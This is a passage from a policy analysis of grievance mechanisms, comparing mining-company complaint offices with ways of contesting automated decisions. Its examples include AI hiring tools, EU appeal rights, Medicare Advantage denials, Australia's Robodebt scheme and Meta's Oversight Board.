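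The wording on these websites can also change what a complaint is about. Only 54 companies explicitly invited human rights claims. Another 274, about half of the sample, accepted them only as breaches of a code of ethics or conduct that mentioned human rights. A villager who believes that a mine has violated her right to water would have to report a breach of the company's code. The staff who handle her report may be trained to look for a dishonest employee, when the cause of the harm is a decision that senior managers approved.

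### Replies to the critics

Defenders of company mechanisms can fairly object that critics study the worst mines. The critics chose the African mines in the argument above because people had made serious allegations about all of them, so these cases show what can happen but not what is typical. A less selective sample might include many grievance offices that repair walls and pay for crops but that researchers have not studied.

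The German study largely answers this objection, because it also examined offices with good reputations. BMZ chose Las Bambas for its accessibility and Cerrejón partly for its dialogue with complainants. *Effective Operational-level Grievance Mechanisms* (ICJ, 2019) likewise relied on help from executives and staff at Cerrejón and North Mara, and ICJ had earlier praised Cerrejón for actively looking for harm and including elements of Wayúu culture. Even these well-regarded offices dealt mainly with smaller harms, while the major disputes went to the courts or the Ombudsman, or led to road protests.

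Some companies seem to learn from complaints. BMZ cites an earlier German study of Peru and Colombia, which found that companies with a mechanism were using its information and drawing conclusions for the future. Gold Fields reports that its South African operation regularly evaluates its mechanism and takes corrective action. But another survey found that some companies did not evaluate their complaints at all. The stream at Val is a better example of a company learning from a complaint, because the complaint concerned a specific practice and the company dealt with it. Complaints can therefore change what a company does, but the documented changes are small and cheap.

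The most persuasive defence of these mechanisms is that many people would otherwise have nowhere to take a complaint. In her foreword to the collection by Wilson and Blackmore, Caroline Rees cites American research from the 1980s that found courts handled barely 10% of grievances, even in a society where people could reach them fairly easily. Someone whose goat is killed at Cerrejón will not take the case to the Constitutional Court. Laplante, a strong critic of these mechanisms, accepts that they may be the only remedy in countries with weak institutions. This is a good reason to keep the grievance offices, but a much weaker reason to let a company decide alone whether its guards shot someone or its waste poisoned a river.

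Critics may also overstate how well these offices contain conflict. Most complaints at Cerrejón close without a correction, but people have continued to sue, and protesters staged more than 200 blockades in 2023. The company says many of these were attempts to make the government provide water, schools and health care. At Las Bambas, an accessible office did not prevent 51 days of stoppage.

Other routes for complaints seem to weaken when something besides the grievance office blocks them, such as a legal waiver or the threat of detention. An office backed by neither can still fail to correct a harm, but it has little power to stop people from taking their complaints elsewhere.

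### Rival proposals for reform

Most reformers would start by improving company practice. BMZ recommends that companies involve local people in designing the mechanism, publish remedies as well as case numbers, and let the staff who meet complainants make binding decisions. The last change would address the lack of authority that Owen and Kemp identify as a cause of deferral. It might settle a land claim faster, but a complaints officer will probably never have the power to move a pipeline.

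Cerrejón's satisfaction figures suggest that companies can improve how they treat individuals. BMZ found that members of the industry body ICMM tended to have stronger mechanisms than other mining companies. But none of the companies it assessed met all the UN criteria, and better grievance offices at Cerrejón and Las Bambas did not settle the largest disputes.

Mechanisms that communities design, or at least jointly control, are harder to judge because so few exist. The closest example is Sakhalin's jointly run indigenous development plan, which has a better-used complaints procedure. Several indigenous interviewees doubted that such a procedure needed to follow tradition, because they thought the old ways of settling disputes no longer worked. They saw Soviet-era distrust of official procedures as a bigger reason for people's reluctance to complain.

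Shared control may therefore matter more than cultural design. The public list of 30 concerns was also a joint effort. It dealt with shared problems from the start and has the best record of any procedure in these studies. But it took a protest campaign to get the list, so it may be hard to reproduce where people have less leverage.

Landowners on Lihir, an island in Papua New Guinea, have that kind of leverage. They mark a grievance with the gold mine by placing gorgor, a ginger plant that serves as a traditional taboo sign. One landowner said this could stop all work at the site without violence. Owen and Kemp warn that such an advantage may be temporary, because companies find ways to counter it.

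The critics who stress company control prefer independent bodies, at least for serious abuses. They want adjudicators whom the company does not appoint, and lawyers and technical experts for complainants. The independent mechanism at Williamson appears to have judged allegations of violence less dismissively than North Mara's company-run office. However, independence does not give a panel authority over the mine's operations, and an outside contractor paid by the company may not be very independent. The critics count Montepuez among their examples of company control.

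BMZ proposes an independent national office that would monitor grievances across the mining sector, check whether remedies were adequate and intervene in difficult cases. In Peru and Colombia the Ombudsman could do this, since it has staff in remote areas and people trust it more than they trust the mines. Las Bambas offers some support for the idea, because the Ombudsman recorded nine conflicts there that did not appear in the company's complaint figures. An office that could compare several mines would also be more likely to notice that they were all causing the same harm, but it would still need the power to make a company act on its findings.

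Laplante argues that states already have a duty to supply that power. Under international human rights law, a state must protect people from abuse by private companies and ensure that victims have an effective remedy. It can let a company provide the remedy, but it remains responsible for the result and so has to supervise the company.

On this point, Laplante mainly disputes a 2013 opinion by the UN human rights office on the Porgera programme. The office compared company remedies with the reparation programmes that governments run after wars and dictatorships, which often use simpler rules than a court. Laplante replies that governments lead those programmes within legal limits, and that international human rights bodies have reviewed them. A company programme with the same flexible rules lacks these checks.

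The best evidence that state power can change company conduct comes from Colombia, where the Constitutional Court changed Cerrejón's conduct on matters that the company's complaints office had hardly touched. Binding rules may also improve complaints offices. BMZ found that multinational companies tended to have stronger grievance mechanisms than smaller national companies, and suggested that due diligence laws abroad might be one reason.

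However, the value of state oversight depends on the state. Madagascar's government owns part of the mine it would supervise. At the mine in Southeast Asia, officials treated a complaint against the project as an act against the national interest, so giving them more authority over complaints would probably have made villagers less safe.

Where the state is a poor supervisor, a company's lenders may have some of a supervisor's power. International lenders required Sakhalin Energy to set up its complaints mechanism, reviewed it repeatedly and sent their own monitors to the island. After the Russian state company Gazprom became the lead shareholder in 2007, residents found the project less open, but the company kept the mechanism and the indigenous plan. Wilson and Blackmore say a key reason it kept them was that it still had to report to the lenders.

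## Applying the UN criteria to AI decisions

The eight criteria already cover an employer that screens job applicants with AI and the firm that sold it the software, as UN bodies have been telling technology companies since 2021. Their later proposals add conditions that a mine's complaints office never needed, chiefly that people should learn that AI was involved in a decision.

### Proposals from UN bodies and others

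The UN human rights office (OHCHR) runs the B-Tech project, which works out what the Guiding Principles mean for digital technology. Its *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021) recommends that technology companies, regulators and legislators use the eight criteria to judge many kinds of remedy process. A companion paper, *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021), tells companies to use the criteria when they design a mechanism, and to let it cover the full range of human rights they might harm.

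OHCHR B-Tech's *Access to remedy and the technology sector*, a paper on the needs of affected people, reports that they struggle to find out which of several companies might owe them a remedy. The rejected warehouse applicant, for example, knows the employer but has probably never heard of the firm that made the software. B-Tech adds that complainants should not have to put a grievance in legal terms, and that independent review makes a company's answer more credible.

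The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) makes the most detailed requests to organisations that use AI. The report, by the Council's Working Group on business and human rights, draws on submissions from more than 75 governments, companies, academics and civil society organisations. It covers deployers, the States and businesses that buy and use AI, but not developers.

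The UN Human Rights Council's Working Group wants States to ensure that people are told before an AI system goes into use and again when it affects their rights. It also wants to move the burden of proof from the person harmed to the company or public authority. Businesses should explain their AI systems in terms people can understand, ask for consent in advance, and set up or join an operational grievance mechanism, or adapt an existing one. They should also use their influence as customers to make AI suppliers cooperate in remedies. Consent is probably the weakest of these protections, because people who need a job will agree to whatever the application form asks.

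In *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, Pi and Proctor (2025) argue that AI regulation concentrates on preventing harm and neglects the people it fails to protect. They follow a harmed person through four steps: starting the process, choosing where to complain, collecting evidence, and responding to the decision. They recommend the eight UN criteria to developers and deployers, and want the law to require a notice telling people they can contest a decision.

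Remedy is also the last of six steps in the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, but the wording is soft. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidance says a company that caused or contributed to harm "may", where possible, seek to restore people to the position they would have been in without the harm. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the guidance for not spelling out the gaps on remedy in other AI laws and standards.

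B-Tech's newest work is about prevention. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), an account of a July 2026 panel in Geneva, describes B-Tech's plan for a guide to human rights due diligence on individual products. Such a guide might help a software firm find the penalty for employment gaps before selling its software, but it would do less for an applicant the software had already rejected.

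### What companies offer people who are not their customers

Few companies seem to offer a complaints procedure to people who are affected by an AI system but are not its customers. Pi and Proctor found it unclear whether companies have procedures designed for AI complaints, or whether such procedures work. The UN Human Rights Council's Working Group names one at the consulting firm Accenture, where staff and other stakeholders can reportedly raise concerns about AI, including its effects on human rights. But the example comes from another organisation's submission, and the Working Group gives no figures for complaints or outcomes.

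The same report describes two related practices. Adecco, a staffing company, says it aims to keep a human in the decision-making loop when it uses AI in recruitment. That may prevent some errors, but a rejected applicant needs someone to review the decision afterwards. In Spain, the delivery company Just Eat signed a collective agreement in 2021 that created a commission to supervise changes to its algorithms. The commission resembles the jointly run procedures at Sakhalin, but it serves current workers rather than applicants.

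Even customers can find it hard to get a decision changed. Some Apple Card customers alleged that women received worse credit terms than men with similar finances, and Pi and Proctor cite reports that "no appeal worked".

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on outcomes. It classifies the responses to 1,060 AI incidents in a public repository compiled largely from news reports. People affected by a system they did not use took part in lawsuits in 27 incidents and in public protest in less than 1%. They had no recorded part in any compensation or design change. The study would miss an employer that quietly answered hundreds of applicants, and the language model that did most of the coding identified the actors correctly only 79% of the time. Still, if companies commonly gave affected non-users a say in remedies, some cases would probably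 have appeared in the data.

### The eight criteria at the warehouse

An employer could set up an office for applicants its software had ranked too low. To meet the accessibility criterion, the job advertisement and the rejection letter would both have to state that software ranks applicants, name the firm that supplied it and explain how to object. "You rejected me in four minutes and I don't know why" should be enough to open a case. Applicants may also fear that complaining will count against them the next time they apply, so the employer should keep complaint records where neither its recruiters nor the software can read them.

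Equitability requires a reason specific enough to dispute. If the employer writes only that other candidates were a better match, the applicant has nothing to answer. It would be far more useful to tell him that the software scored him 63 out of 100 after deducting 12 points for a 24-month employment gap, and that the employer shortlisted everyone with 70 or more. He could then explain that he was caring for his father, and that without the deduction he would have scored 75 and been shortlisted. Many systems do not add up points this simply, but the employer can still rerun the application without the gap and tell him whether the result changes.

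He should also be able to see the decision record, which would contain the details the software read from his application, the software version in use that day, the score, the cut-off, and what the recruiter did next. Pi and Proctor cite research suggesting that too much detail confuses people, so the letter could give the short reason and offer the full record on request, preferably with an adviser who can interpret it. The software firm may object that the record reveals trade secrets. The UN Human Rights Council's Working Group thinks algorithmic transparency should take precedence over such claims, especially where the risk to human rights is high. An employer would be wise to agree on disclosure with the firm before buying the software.

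Time matters more here than at most mines, because a mining company can still repair a wall next year, but the warehouse job may be gone in two weeks. For predictability to help applicants, the procedure needs a deadline within the hiring round, or a rule that puts successful complainants first in line for the next vacancy. A benefits agency could make payments while it reviews a complaint. Applicants should also know what happens if the software firm does not answer the employer's questions.

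A legitimate office needs a reviewer who did not accept the original ranking, does not work for the software firm and has the authority to overturn the result. She should read the application before she sees the score, or she may simply agree with it. The UN Human Rights Council's Working Group suggests that independent bodies or joint industry schemes could handle complaints, which might suit employers too small to staff an office.

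The applicant complains only that the penalty was unfair to him. To meet the rights-compatibility criterion, the employer would also have to check whether the penalty discriminates. Penalizing career gaps spent caring for others probably affects women more, because they do more unpaid caring. If so, an interview for one man is too small a remedy. He also should not have to sign a legal waiver to get the interview.

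Some uses of AI may fail this criterion no matter how good the complaints office is. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* reports that in June 2026 the UN human rights office urged States to keep AI out of high-risk settings, including welfare administration, if they cannot effectively reduce the risks. If such a system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the agency should stop using it rather than improve the complaint form.

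For transparency, the employer would publish figures for each AI system, because a company-wide total can hide one bad product among several good ones. The useful figures are the numbers of decisions made, complaints received, results reversed, and system changes made because of complaints. The trade association techUK (2026) suggests that technology companies report the number of complaints, the average resolution time and user satisfaction. Cerrejón's office would have scored well on resolution time and user satisfaction. techUK also suggests reporting corrective action after bias audits, but not after complaints.

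Continuous learning depends on how staff file the cases. For each complaint, they should record the system's name and version and the disputed feature, so that ten complaints about employment gaps appear together. Most people with the same grievance will never complain, so when a complaint is upheld, the employer should also test the software on other applicants' records.

Engagement and dialogue is the hardest criterion to satisfy, because rejected applicants have no equivalent of a village meeting where the employer could consult them. The employer could instead consult carers' organisations, unions, job centres and a paid panel of past applicants about the design of the office. According to a 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council, many technology companies have no direct relationship with the groups most at risk, especially in the global South. At the Geneva panel, Pria Chetty of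 Research ICT Africa pointed out that a product can comply fully with the rules where it was designed and still fail people elsewhere. A screening tool tuned to office careers in California, for instance, may have no sensible way to assess seasonal farm work in Kenya.

### Villagers and applicants

A rejected job applicant has more trouble recognizing harm than a villager who can see the crack in her wall. Most applicants are rejected, many deservedly, and he cannot compare his score with anyone else's. Pi and Proctor give the example of iTutorGroup, whose hiring software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each rejection looked like an isolated event until someone examined them together. A rejected applicant is more like the people near the Madagascar mine, who could not taste uranium in their water and depended on outsiders to test it.

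Telling people that AI was used solves part of this problem, but *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than one in five of the 135 countries it assessed require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems. Pittsburgh used a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year and a half before researchers made its use public. An applicant who does receive a notice learns that software ranked him, but gets no evidence that the ranking was wrong.

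Proving the cause is hard for both complainants. The Latin American mine expected villagers to supply their own evidence, and an applicant who had to do the same would need access to software that its maker keeps secret. Teachers in Houston took their schools to court because they could not check the algorithmic ratings that put their jobs at risk, which the developer treated as a trade secret. The people who run the software can test the cause much more easily than a mine's investigators can, since an employer can rerun an application in seconds, while nobody can repeat the drilling beside the same house to see whether the wall cracks. This is a strong argument for shifting the burden of proof to the party that can most easily establish the cause.

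People who live near a mine usually know who else has been harmed and can protest together, as the women at Porgera did. Job applicants rejected by an AI system are scattered across one or more countries, and only the employer has a list of them. They could act together through a union or consumer group if the grievance office told complainants that others had raised the same issue and offered to put them in touch. The employer has little reason to do this voluntarily, so it would probably have to be a legal or contractual duty.

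Applicants also have much less leverage than villagers, who can block a road, as they did at Las Bambas. A rejected applicant has no similar way to put pressure on the employer, who may never need anything from him again. A benefit claimant is in an even weaker position because there is no other agency to apply to. In Brazil's emergency aid programme, court action was often the only way to challenge a wrong decision, according to the digital rights network APC (2025).

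Pressure on behalf of scattered applicants has to come from others. Xiao and colleagues recorded public outcry in only 9% of incidents, whereas regulators and other government bodies imposed fines, bans or other penalties in 101 of the 114 incidents that had any. Publicity can work when a campaign has an identifiable target. Students and an advocacy group built widespread opposition to exam-monitoring software at the University of British Columbia, but unlike scattered applicants, students share a campus and can recognise one another. Independent bodies that could apply pressure for these applicants are also rare, since Adams and colleagues found independent AI oversight bodies in only 28 countries.

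### Faults that the developer or the deployer controls

A mining company usually controls the rig that cracked the wall, but the employer may not control the fault in its software. The applicant cannot tell who does, because these hypothetical faults would all look the same to him.

| Fault | Who can correct it | What the employer can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| The employer told the software to penalise gaps | Employer | Remove the penalty |
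| Recruiters never read below the top 50 | Employer | Sample lower-ranked applications |
| The software firm trained it on past hiring decisions that disfavoured carers | Software firm | Stop using the ranking and review applicants by hand |
| The software misreads dates in some CVs | Software firm | Ask for dates on a separate form |
| An update to the general AI model inside the product changed the scores | Model developer, or the software firm if it can choose the version | Suspend the ranking |

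The employer can always act, if only by switching the ranking off. It chose to use the software and sent the rejection, so it should receive the complaint and provide the remedy without waiting to establish whose fault it was. It can then recover the cost from the software firm if their contract allows. Under the Guiding Principles, an employer that set the penalty itself caused the harm, and one that bought the software without testing it probably contributed to the harm. Neither employer could fairly claim to be merely linked to the harm through a supplier.

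Companies try to pass the responsibility on. Spain's professional football league was fined over biometric identification in stadiums, for allegedly failing to assess the data protection risks first. According to the UN Human Rights Council's Working Group, the league answered that it was not responsible for processing the data. The Latin American mine gave a similar answer about the police closures. When several companies contribute to an AI system, they can all give this answer at once. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* has separate recommendations for suppliers, developers of general models, developers who build products on them, and deployers, and any of them might have contributed to a bad score.

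The UN proposals differ in focus. The Working Group addressed deployers, while B-Tech's planned guide is about product development. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports that the UN human rights office wants due diligence duties for companies across the supply chain, including developers and deployers. Even with such duties, someone would have to decide how a complaint gets from the employer to the firm that can change the model. The purchase contract is the obvious place to settle this. It could require the developer to investigate complaints within a set time, share the relevant records and tell other customers about confirmed faults.

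A small employer can't dictate those terms to a large software firm. The UN Human Rights Council's Working Group recommends that companies combine their influence and share what they learn, since many of them buy from the same developers. Sharing would also reveal patterns that no single employer could see. If 300 employers each received two complaints a year about employment gaps, each could reasonably treat its two as isolated cases, but a developer that received all 600 could not reasonably dismiss them that way.

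### Logs, reruns and bulk reversal

AI has advantages over mining once someone has confirmed a fault. If the employer has kept its records, it can rerun last year's 8,000 rejected applications without the penalty and find, say, the 240 people who would have reached the shortlist. This look-back review might take an afternoon, whereas the one that the monitors proposed at Williamson would have required someone to read each file. Moving a rig at a mine protects only the houses near it, but correcting the software protects every later applicant. If the developer makes the correction, it can reach every employer that uses the product.

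UK exam boards have already reversed algorithmic decisions in bulk. After using an algorithm to assign grades, they withdrew the results and went back to teachers' assessments. Pi and Proctor count this as an important correction, but note that it did not make up for students' distress or the opportunities they lost during the delay.

A remedy is harder to provide in hiring, because a shortlist has a fixed number of places. If the 240 people had been ranked higher, others would have been ranked lower, and some of those others now have the jobs. A sensible employer would not dismiss them, so the 240 would have to settle for interviews, priority for later vacancies or money. Remedies are simpler for benefits that go to everyone who qualifies, because the agency can pay arrears to one person without taking anything from another.

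These advantages also disappear if the employer deletes the applications or the software firm replaces the model. Training involves some randomness, so a model retrained on the same data may produce different scores. A reliable test needs the version that made the decision, and someone has to store that version for as long as people can complain.

Companies also have a reason not to look for other victims. BSR reports that companies hesitate to admit responsibility for harm because they fear legal claims, bad publicity and setting a precedent. A mining company that admits cracking one wall may owe one repair, but an employer that admits its software wrongly penalised one carer has more or less admitted it for all 240, and the software firm may have admitted it for every customer. Because other victims are easy to find, companies could be less willing to uphold the complaint that would reveal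 them. They can reverse the single decision "as an exception" without addressing whether the software wronged anyone else.

Companies can also correct the software without telling anyone. Future applicants would benefit, but the man with the two-year gap would never learn that he had been right. Xiao and colleagues found AI design changes in 112 incidents and compensation in 65. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern at the mines, where complainants sometimes received a remedy but practices seldom changed. The comparison is loose, because most of the AI incidents had already reached the press, while the mining figures come largely from ordinary complaints. Still, it suggests that technology companies find it easier to change a product than to pay the people it has harmed.

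### What transfers from mining and what would go wrong again

The criteria of legitimacy, predictability and rights-compatibility apply to AI decisions with little change. An applicant contesting an AI decision needs an independent reviewer, a useful deadline and an adequate remedy for much the same reasons as a villager with a complaint about an extractive project.

The other five criteria need new conditions, because an employer could satisfy their original wording fairly well without doing any of the following. An AI complaints office is accessible only if people are told that AI assessed them. It is equitable only if they get a specific reason and the decision record without having to prove how the software works. Transparency requires published figures to identify the system and its version. Learning requires tests that cover people who did not complain, plus a binding process for taking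 problems to the developer. Dialogue requires someone to represent applicants who will never meet each other.

Some failures of mining grievance mechanisms are less likely to recur when applicants contest AI hiring decisions. Rejected applicants seldom have to fear armed guards, and they should be easier to find than the missing complainants at Williamson because the employer has their email addresses. Administrative failures would probably recur with little change, with staff reviewing their own department's decisions, closing cases to meet a deadline, and ruling complaints out of scope because a supplier was responsible. An employer that feared 240 claims would also find legal waivers attractive.

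The most likely failure is the one at Cerrejón, where the grievance office settles each case courteously but the cause remains. A recruiter can offer an interview to every carer who complains, at almost no cost, and leave the penalty in place for carers who don't. If an employer rejected 8,000 applicants, received six complaints and resolved them all within a week, its complaints register would look better than the one at Cerrejón or Las Bambas, and there would probably be no protest outside to show that the problem remained.

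## Records of appeals against automated decisions

Large appeal systems already handle disputes over decisions that software makes or helps to make about social media posts, nursing care and welfare debts. Unlike the imagined office for rejected job applicants, these systems have records. Most of them exist because a law requires them, which is not true of a mine's complaints office. The published figures usually cover how often people appeal and how often they win, but only court cases and public inquiries show whether the organisation then changed its rule.

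### Rights in force in December 2026

Three EU laws give people some way to question an automated decision.

| Provision | What a person can get | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 85 | A complaint to a national authority about a breach of the Act | In force since August 2026 |
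| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision | In force since August 2026, but probably unusable until December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A free internal appeal against an online platform's decision about content or an account | In force since February 2024 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | Review by a certified outside body, which cannot bind the platform | In force since February 2024 |

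Only Article 22(3) lets the rejected warehouse applicant contest the rejection itself. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and are based solely on automated processing, so an employer may argue that a recruiter who glanced at the ranking made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

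In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have had doubts too, since EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft left the change out. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the old text still applies.

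The EU postponed much of the AI Act in July 2026. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, does not change Articles 85 and 86. But Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only for decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring and benefits software as high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer can answer a request for an explanation by saying that no system is yet legally high-risk. Even after that date, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A screening tool that an employer installs next year and never substantially redesigns may never be covered.

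Article 85 is easier to use, since anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, but it offers less because it does not entitle the complainant to a new decision. The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office act on complaints about the systems it supervises. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published in summer 2026 by the privacy think tank FPF, reports that several countries had not yet appointed all the authorities they need.

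In the United States, people often lack even these rights. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, read 49 AI policy documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. They found that North Carolina's duties to keep track of its own AI systems were in effect, but its AI-specific procedures for challenging and correcting a decision were only advisory. The state tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing this instruction says it creates no enforceable right, so someone who never got a notice cannot use it to demand one. This may change, because the state's roadmap gives each recommendation an owner and a date.

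Federal policy, by contrast, now requires less of agencies. A 2024 memorandum required them to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. People who don't know that software was involved can still appeal, but they are unlikely to dispute what the software did.

### Appeals against EU platforms and US health insurers

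The European Commission reports that since 2024 users have filed about 165 million appeals against platforms' moderation decisions through the internal procedures that Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires. Platforms reversed about 30% of those decisions, or nearly 50 million. Platforms record billions of moderation decisions a year in a public database, so users probably appealed only a few percent of them.

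Far fewer people take their appeal to an outside body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, found against the platform in more than three quarters of its early decisions. But that figure includes cases the user won by default because the platform had not sent the content for review, so it partly measures how well platforms cooperate.

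Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its insurers require prior authorisation for many treatments, meaning they must agree to pay before the patient receives care. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024.

| | EU platforms, internal appeals | EU outside bodies | Medicare Advantage |
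|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Since 2024 | First half of 2025 | 2024 |
| Adverse decisions | Billions | Not comparable | 4.1 million |
| Appeals | About 165 million | Over 1,800 | About 470,000 |
| Appeal rate | Probably a few percent at most | Tiny | 11.5% |
| Overturn rate | About 30% | 52% | About 81% |

An overturn rate differs from an error rate because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and because doctors often send the insurer records that were missing from the original request. The insurer may then approve a treatment it had reasonably refused on the earlier evidence. Still, if four out of five patients who appeal win, many who did not appeal would probably have won too.

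It is harder to tell how many of these appeals concern automated decisions. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users whether they used automated means to reach a decision, and platforms mark a large share of their decisions as automated. But the Commission's total combines appeals against automated and human decisions, so it does not show which kind is wrong more often. The Medicare figures do not identify which denials involved an algorithm.

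The best-known suspected case is nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool to wrongfully deny coverage. They said that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only advises the people who decide, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI. In September 2025 a judge refused to let the company limit the evidence it had to hand over. That evidence may show how often staff departed from the tool's estimate, which appeal statistics cannot show.

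### Why many reversals can leave a rule in place

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests under one rule. At the 2024 rates, 115 patients appeal and about 93 of them win, which leaves 907 denials in place. If the rule is wrong in every case, the insurer still avoids paying for about nine out of ten treatments it owed. Handling the appeals takes staff time, but that probably costs much less than the treatments would have. A company in this position could keep the rule without bad intentions, because it has no financial reason to look for a fault.

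The procedure also limits what an appeal can change, because the reviewer decides only whether this patient should receive this treatment. She may conclude that the software underestimates how long stroke patients need care, but it will still produce the same estimate for the next patient. Each reversal corrects only one case unless somebody counts the reversals for each rule and has the authority to act on the count.

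Reversing a decision on appeal can protect the rule behind it from a court challenge. People with the best evidence and the most persistence are also the most likely to sue, and a reversal leaves them little to sue about. Companies at the mines sought the same result by asking for a legal waiver, which an organisation may never need if it concedes every strong case.

### Robodebt

For years, Australia's welfare agencies lost individual appeals but kept using the method that had led to them. The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, describes this history.

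The scheme looked for people who had earned more than they had reported to the welfare agency. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. But Australian benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claim benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. The software would average her income to A$500 a fortnight, apply that figure to the fortnights when she was on benefits, and calculate a debt even though she had reported her income correctly.

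The agency asked recipients to explain the discrepancy, often with payslips from several years earlier. If they could not, it used the average. From 2016 the process ran largely without the checks staff had previously made, so it reached far more people. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had internal legal advice from 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law.

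People could ask the agency for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent and could set a debt aside. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an averaged income did not prove a debt and that the recipient did not have to disprove one. He reached the same conclusion in other cases that year.

On paper, this was a better appeal than most mining companies offer, because the decision-maker was an outsider with power over the result. But several features of the system kept the rulings from reaching the scheme:

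- The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.
- Each decision bound the agency only in the case before the tribunal. The agency could recalculate or cancel that debt and go on averaging everyone else's income.
- The agency could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, where a ruling would have been public. It did not appeal against Carney's decisions, although it continued to act as if they were wrong.
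- Neither department had a reliable system for bringing an important ruling to the senior lawyers and officials who could have stopped the scheme.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, also investigated the scheme in 2017. An ombudsman can examine a whole system and publish the results, which the tribunal's first level could not do. But the Commission found that officials had misled the investigation, and the Ombudsman's April report did not settle whether averaging was lawful.

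The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone only after two people sued. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought the first case for Madeleine Masterton in early 2019, but the agency recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court little to decide. In November 2019 the government conceded the second case, Deanna Amato's, and the Federal Court declared that her debt had no lawful basis. The practice ended that month, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

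A class action then won redress for the others that their individual appeals could not. In 2020 the government announced refunds of about A$720 million and settled the class action. The court that approved the settlement found that the government had used the scheme to claim more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people without a lawful basis. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

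Holmes's recommendations about the tribunal concerned what happened after it ruled, and she did not conclude that it should have been more independent. She recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions that raise significant points of law or policy, and that the departments identify such decisions and bring them to senior legal officers. Both proposals would cost little, and either might have ended the scheme in 2017, but officials who had already set aside their own lawyers' advice might have ignored the tribunal's rulings as well.

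### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an appeals procedure that formally separates individual remedies from system corrections. Its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts paid through a trust that Meta funds, has decided appeals since January 2021. If the Board decides that a post should go back up, Meta must restore it unless that would break the law. Meta should also treat identical posts in a similar context the same way where feasible. When the Board recommends a change to a policy or to the software that enforces it, Meta has to reply in public but can refuse.

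Meta's Oversight Board can hear almost none of the appeals it receives. In 2023 users sent it nearly 400,000, and it issued just over 50 decisions. It overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of them, but it picks cases that raise wider questions, so this percentage is a poor measure of Meta's overall accuracy.

In a case from Colombia, someone at Meta had added a cartoon of police violence to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removed every matching post. The Oversight Board found that 215 users had appealed and that human reviewers had decided 98% of those appeals in the users' favor. Meta nevertheless left the cartoon in the bank, and the software kept deleting it, until the case reached the Board. In 2022 the Board recommended that Meta reassess any banked image with high rates of appeal and of successful appeal.

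In an earlier case, Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the rules allowed this for health purposes. Meta restored the post before the Board ruled and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The government had used a similar tactic against Masterton with more success. The Board decided Meta's case anyway and recommended that the company get better at detecting text about breast cancer in images. Meta made the change, and in 30 days in early 2023 it sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

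By the end of 2025 the Board had made more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta had fully or partly carried out about three quarters of them, or had reported progress. This record is far better documented than any mine's, but the three-quarters figure overstates what Meta has done because it combines finished changes with promised ones. The Board separately tracks whether Meta has published evidence of a change, which is a more useful measure. Recommendations also differ in how much they require of a company, and a company can accept many small ones while declining the few that matter most.

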